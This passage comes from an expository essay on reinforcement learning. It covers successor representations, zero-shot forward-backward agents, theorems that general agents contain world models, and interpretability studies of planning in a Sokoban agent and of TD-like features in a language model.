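| Jaco robot arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant in a maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Handling several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Handling several objects, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

The one-step version scored higher than the original in eight of the ten sets, and 1.4 times as high on average. Most of that gain comes from the quadruped and the robot arm, and in five of the eight sets the difference is within the usual variation between training runs. The one-step version's error in the three-state problem had been at least 100,000 times smaller than the original's, but its gain in performance on these larger problems was moderate and uneven. In the three sets where the agents had to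 steer through the teleporter maze or handle objects without images, both versions did much worse than the best alternative. The comparison didn't include an agent trained on each task separately, so we can't tell from the scores how close any of the unsupervised methods came to ordinary training.

Some inaccuracy is unavoidable. Zheng and colleagues prove that to represent every policy's occupancy exactly, the lists F and B must be at least as long as the number of state-action pairs. A maze with a thousand squares and four actions would require lists of 4,000 numbers, and an environment with continuous states would require infinitely long ones. With shorter lists, the predicted values are always badly wrong for some rewards. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone would want to use those rewards.

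The predictions can even take impossible values. True occupancy is never negative, and the ratio of an agent's overall occupancy to that in the data must average 1 across the data. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) calculate this ratio from a trained forward-backward network and use it to choose a better z. They first pass the network's output through a function that makes every number positive, then rescale the results to average 1, two corrections that an exact successor measure would not need.

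Predictions may also be less reliable for the distant future. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, suggest this on the strength of earlier work, and they show how an agent could get by with shorter predictions. Suppose it follows a first policy from s until it reaches w, then switches to a second. Its discounted occupancy of j is

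M₁(s, j) + [M₁(s, w) / M₁(w, w)] × [M₂(w, j) − M₁(w, j)],

where M₁ and M₂ are the tables for the two policies. The fraction discounts for the time it takes to reach w, and the last bracket replaces what the first policy would have done after w with what the second will do.

At the fork on the path from A1, the first policy always turned to C1, so its table had 0 for D1. If the second policy turns to D1 and the agent switches to it at B1, the agent's occupancy of D1 from A1 is 0 + 0.9 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.81, and its occupancy of C1 is 0.81 + 0.9 × (0 − 0.9) = 0. Both values are correct, and the agent can calculate them without walking from A1 again. Stojanovic and Proutiere use the formula to train an agent that picks its own intermediate goals. They report that it did better than agents without such goals and matched the best comparable methods on tasks that consist of reaching a place.

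### Changing the environment after training

All these agents met new rewards in the environment they had trained in, so their success corresponds to passing reward revaluation and sometimes policy revaluation. They do much worse when the transitions change. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained forward-backward agents on random movements from several grids with walls and doors in different places. The agents couldn't see which layout they were in. They learned to head for the right door when trained on one layout at a time, but when the layouts were mixed, they did badly in all of them, including those they had trained on.

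This happens because the network averages over layouts. Suppose the goal is two steps away through a left-hand door in one layout and through a right-hand door in the other, while a six-step detour works in both. With γ at 0.9, the goal has an occupancy of 0.81 through an open door and 0 through a locked one. The network predicts 0.405 for each door, which is correct as an average over the training data but wrong in either layout. The detour has an occupancy of 0.53 in both, so the agent always takes it, even though it is never the best route.

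Grigsby and colleagues found the same thing in their 81-cell grid, where agents that had adapted well to new rewards in one layout failed once training included several layouts. They also tested a simulated humanoid robot that had to copy 4.6 hours of recorded movements while wind and gravity varied. The table shows the average error in its joint positions, so lower is better.

| Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar wind and gravity |
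|---|---|---|
| One set of conditions | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied conditions | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied conditions, with an estimate of the current ones | 121.5 | 145.9 |

The agent trained in one set of conditions made errors 66 per cent larger when the wind and gravity changed. Training in varied conditions made it more robust but worse in familiar conditions, as one would expect from averaging. The errors measure movement rather than predicted occupancy, so they don't show exactly which predictions went wrong.

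The agent in the last row of the table has an extra network that estimates the current conditions from recent experience. Bobrin and colleagues' agent similarly condenses a short recording of movements in the new layout, without rewards, into a list of numbers, h. The forward network takes h as an input alongside z. In tests that included 20 unfamiliar four-room layouts and 4 unfamiliar wind directions, agents that used h earned up to twice as much reward as agents that didn't.

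Unlike an ordinary SR, this method allows a single recording to change distant predictions, because the recording alters h, which affects the predictions from every state at once. A commuter built this way could find the fence on her Saturday walk and, on Monday, no longer expect the left turn to take her to the bar, but only if her training had included enough blocked bridges for the network to learn how a fence at the far end changes the predictions from the office door.

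## Do agents trained only on reward also come to predict future states?

Designers build a successor representation (SR) agent to predict states, so its predictions are not evidence about whether agents trained only on reward also predict them. If those agents do predict states, they learned to because it helped them earn more reward.

An agent's values also don't show whether it predicts future states, because different futures can give the same value. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a state has a value of 8.1. The agent may be two steps from a reward of 10 (0.81 × 10), be one step from a reward of 9 (0.9 × 9), or have an even chance of getting 18 on the next step (0.9 × 0.5 × 18).

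### What a table of values leaves out

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, base a proof on this ambiguity. Their agent starts at a fork, and each turn leads to a different second fork, where one branch gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. Without discounting, both turns and both second forks have a value of 2. Someone who knew only these values could not work out which second fork each turn leads to. They conclude that no method applied after training can use an agent's values to recover which states it expects.

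This is right for values on their own, but an observer who also knows where each action leads can follow the highest-valued action from state to state and list where the agent will go. Yau and colleagues reply that such a simulation may not match the experience that produced the values. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded play, and it stopped taking cards too early. Its values reflected an exaggerated risk of going bust, and simulating the real game would not have revealed this.

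They found this with a "belief map", a second table that they update during training. Whenever the agent changes an action's value, they change the action's expected future visits by the same rule, with the same learning rate and the same assumed next action. The result is an SR for state-action pairs. If both tables start at zero, this SR always matches the agent's values, much as in Lehnert and Littman's proof. The match isn't guaranteed for neural networks, which start from random numbers.

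However, the agent never uses the belief map, so deleting it would not change the agent's choices. The map shows which predictions would justify the values, but not whether the agent makes any. The proof also covers only the values. A neural network that outputs 8.1 has many internal activations that could contain information about where the reward is.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

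Another approach is to ask what an agent must have learned in order to behave as well as it does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must contain an approximate one-step transition model, whatever its training. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
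- The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness.
- It receives a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

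The proof includes a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot is in the house with the stiff cat flap, and we want to learn how often the flap opens when pushed. We ask the robot to push the flap from the kitchen ten times, coming back each time it gets through. It can aim to get through either at most r times or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. It waits to choose "at most r" and pushes to choose "more than r".

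If the flap opens one time in five, the robot has a 38 per cent chance of getting through at most once and a 68 per cent chance of getting through at most twice. An optimal robot therefore aims for "more than r" when r is 1 and for "at most r" when r is 2. An observer can infer from this switch that the flap opens with a probability between about 0.16 and 0.26. With 100 pushes, the switch comes when r is 20, and the range narrows to between 0.196 and 0.206. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition model.

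For an imperfect agent the switch may come early or late, but Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability of the transition. If P is 0.2 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for one that succeeds only a tenth as often. If the weaker agent keeps that success rate up to depth 10,001, its maximum error falls to 0.018. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a lot about its environment if its goals are long enough. But an agent may know almost nothing about a rare transition. When P is 0.01 and n is 101, the maximum error for a perfect agent is 0.014, which is larger than P.

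When n is 1, the formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no procedure could recover useful limits on the transition probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate goals. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work on the next step, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that is. Pushing is the best way into the garden whether the flap opens one time in five or four times in five, so the robot would push in both houses.

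### From many goals back to one reward

The theorem is hard to apply to agents trained on reward, mainly because most of them pursue only one reward. Our commuter turns left every evening, which is the right choice in any town where the best drink is on the left, so we can learn very little about the streets from that. The theorem would cover an agent that had learned from reward to reach many different goals, if it succeeded often enough.

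This also explains why the theorem doesn't conflict with the proof by Yau and colleagues, whose agent had values for only one set of rewards. Values for many sets of rewards contain far more information. If the reward is 1 in state j and 0 everywhere else, the value of state s is M(s, j), so the values for every s and j under one policy make up an SR. An agent that stores only values could therefore have all the information in a table of state predictions.

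But an agent can have this information without predicting anything. An observer could extract the transition model in the same way from a printed list of the right action for every goal and every history, yet nobody would say that the list predicts anything. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan.

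They also tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from recordings of random movement, and those with longer recordings could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's last assumption, yet the average error in the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The environment had no reward function, so the experiment tested the extraction procedure but doesn't show that training on reward produces agents with such broad abilities.

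### Randomness, memory and patchy competence

Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The proof needs a limit like this because an agent could simply toss a coin between "at most r" and "more than r". It would succeed half the time whatever the flap does, which is always at least half as often as the best possible agent, and we could learn nothing about the flap from its choices. If δ is 0.1, the agent has to favour the likelier option whenever that option's chance of success is above about 56 per cent.

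Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent has to master. The either-or goal for ten pushes covers all 1,024 sequences of successes and failures, whereas his smaller class of goals offers the agent only two sequences at a time. He also extends the result to agents that don't see the full state. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav reach a similar conclusion for optimal agents that an observer can repeatedly return to roughly the same situation. The model they extract predicts the agent's observations.

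The extraction also requires giving the agent one goal after another and comparing its responses. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier theorems treat the agent as a mapping from a known task to a policy. An agent that has to work out its situation from experience isn't told its task, so whatever it knows about its environment must be in its memory. The paper examines what that memory has to contain.

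*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent isn't competent at all the goals, one can construct a second model that accounts for the same behaviour but differs from the true one in at least one transition. This is compatible with the low average error in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, because an average can be low while some entries are wrong. The paper adds that general agents are typically close to optimal only at certain decisive transitions, such as bottlenecks, and its guarantees concentrate on those. The robot, for example, might know the flap well but not the far end of the garden.

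### Reading plans inside a Sokoban agent

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent predicts states while choosing an action, so researchers have looked inside trained networks. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board, and it updates these numbers three times before each move.

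Bush and colleagues tried to predict two things from the 32 numbers at each square. The first was whether the agent would step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it would come next time. The second was whether it would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take weighted sums of a network's activations, to make these predictions. The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so the agent had computed something about its own future that was not easy to read from the board alone.

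These predictions resemble a row of an SR more than a one-step transition model, because they extend many steps ahead and depend on the agent's own policy. But they give the direction of the next visit, whereas an SR gives a discounted count of all future visits.

When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a puzzle, the probes also became more accurate as the network kept updating. In some puzzles, the decoded route changed from an obvious path that wouldn't work to a longer one that would. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent searches for a plan, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A plain SR agent would look up a stored row instead.

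### Does the agent use what the probe finds?

A probe can find information that the network never uses. An engine's noise reveals how fast it is running, but muffling the noise doesn't slow the engine down. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the supposed prediction and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they also added the pattern for the correct direction until the agent had moved or pushed the box that way. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.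 The table shows the success rates on 200 puzzles of each type.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe's patterns worked better than the random ones in every case, most clearly in the third layer. But the random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one set to the next, perhaps because any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Part of the effect could also be local, since an agent that only read the direction on the square in front of it would turn onto the long route too. However, in the examples Bush and colleagues give, the rest of the decoded plan changed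 to fit the new route, including squares they had not altered.

Richens and colleagues worry more generally that arguments from such experiments may be circular, because researchers who assume that an agent will adapt sensibly when they alter its internal model have already assumed that it has one. I think the Sokoban experiment largely avoids this problem, because it tested whether the agent adapted and could have shown that it didn't.

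Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues tested the agent repeatedly over its first 50 million training steps. Extra time to think did not reliably help it solve more puzzles until the probes could read its predictions well.

This is the most direct evidence that training on reward can lead an agent to predict future states and use the predictions, but the setup was unusually favorable. A Sokoban player who doesn't look ahead gets stuck, the network's layers have the same layout as the board, and the agent sees the whole board at every step. The agent could adjust its plan when walls appeared or disappeared, but it could see those changes, whereas the commuter has to remember the fence on Monday. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic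 environment.

### Successor-like signals in a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for similar signals in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. The model was not trained on reward, but nobody designed it to use TD learning or an SR, so the study bears on whether such computations can emerge without being designed in.

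The researchers described simple reward tasks to the model in text and let it learn by trial and error within the conversation. They then searched for signals resembling TD errors using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a set of features, few of which are active at once. In a task with two choices in a row, the best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the errors of a simulated model-free learner. Switching off that feature made the model earn less reward and behave less like the simulated learner. Its behaviour didn't become less like the learner's when they switched off an unrelated feature.

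Another task had no rewards. The model read a sequence of 401 names from a random walk on a network of 15 items in three clusters, and had to predict each next name. Its features matched an SR of the network better than a one-step transition model, with maximum correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. They also matched the errors from learning an SR (0.60) much better than they matched how surprising each step was under the one-step model (0.18). The model's accuracy was 24.3 per cent, which was close to the highest possible because each item had about four possible successors. It fell to 18.9 per cent when Demircan and colleagues switched off the feature that best matched the SR's errors.

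The intervention shows that the feature helps predict the next name, but not that the model uses it to learn an SR. A simpler explanation for the correlations is that the feature may only summarise the recent past. Such a summary would also resemble an SR, because a random walk on a network with two-way links looks the same forwards and backwards, as with the rodents that run along walls in both directions. A network with one-way links would distinguish the two explanations, because the items that lead to a given name would differ from those that follow it.
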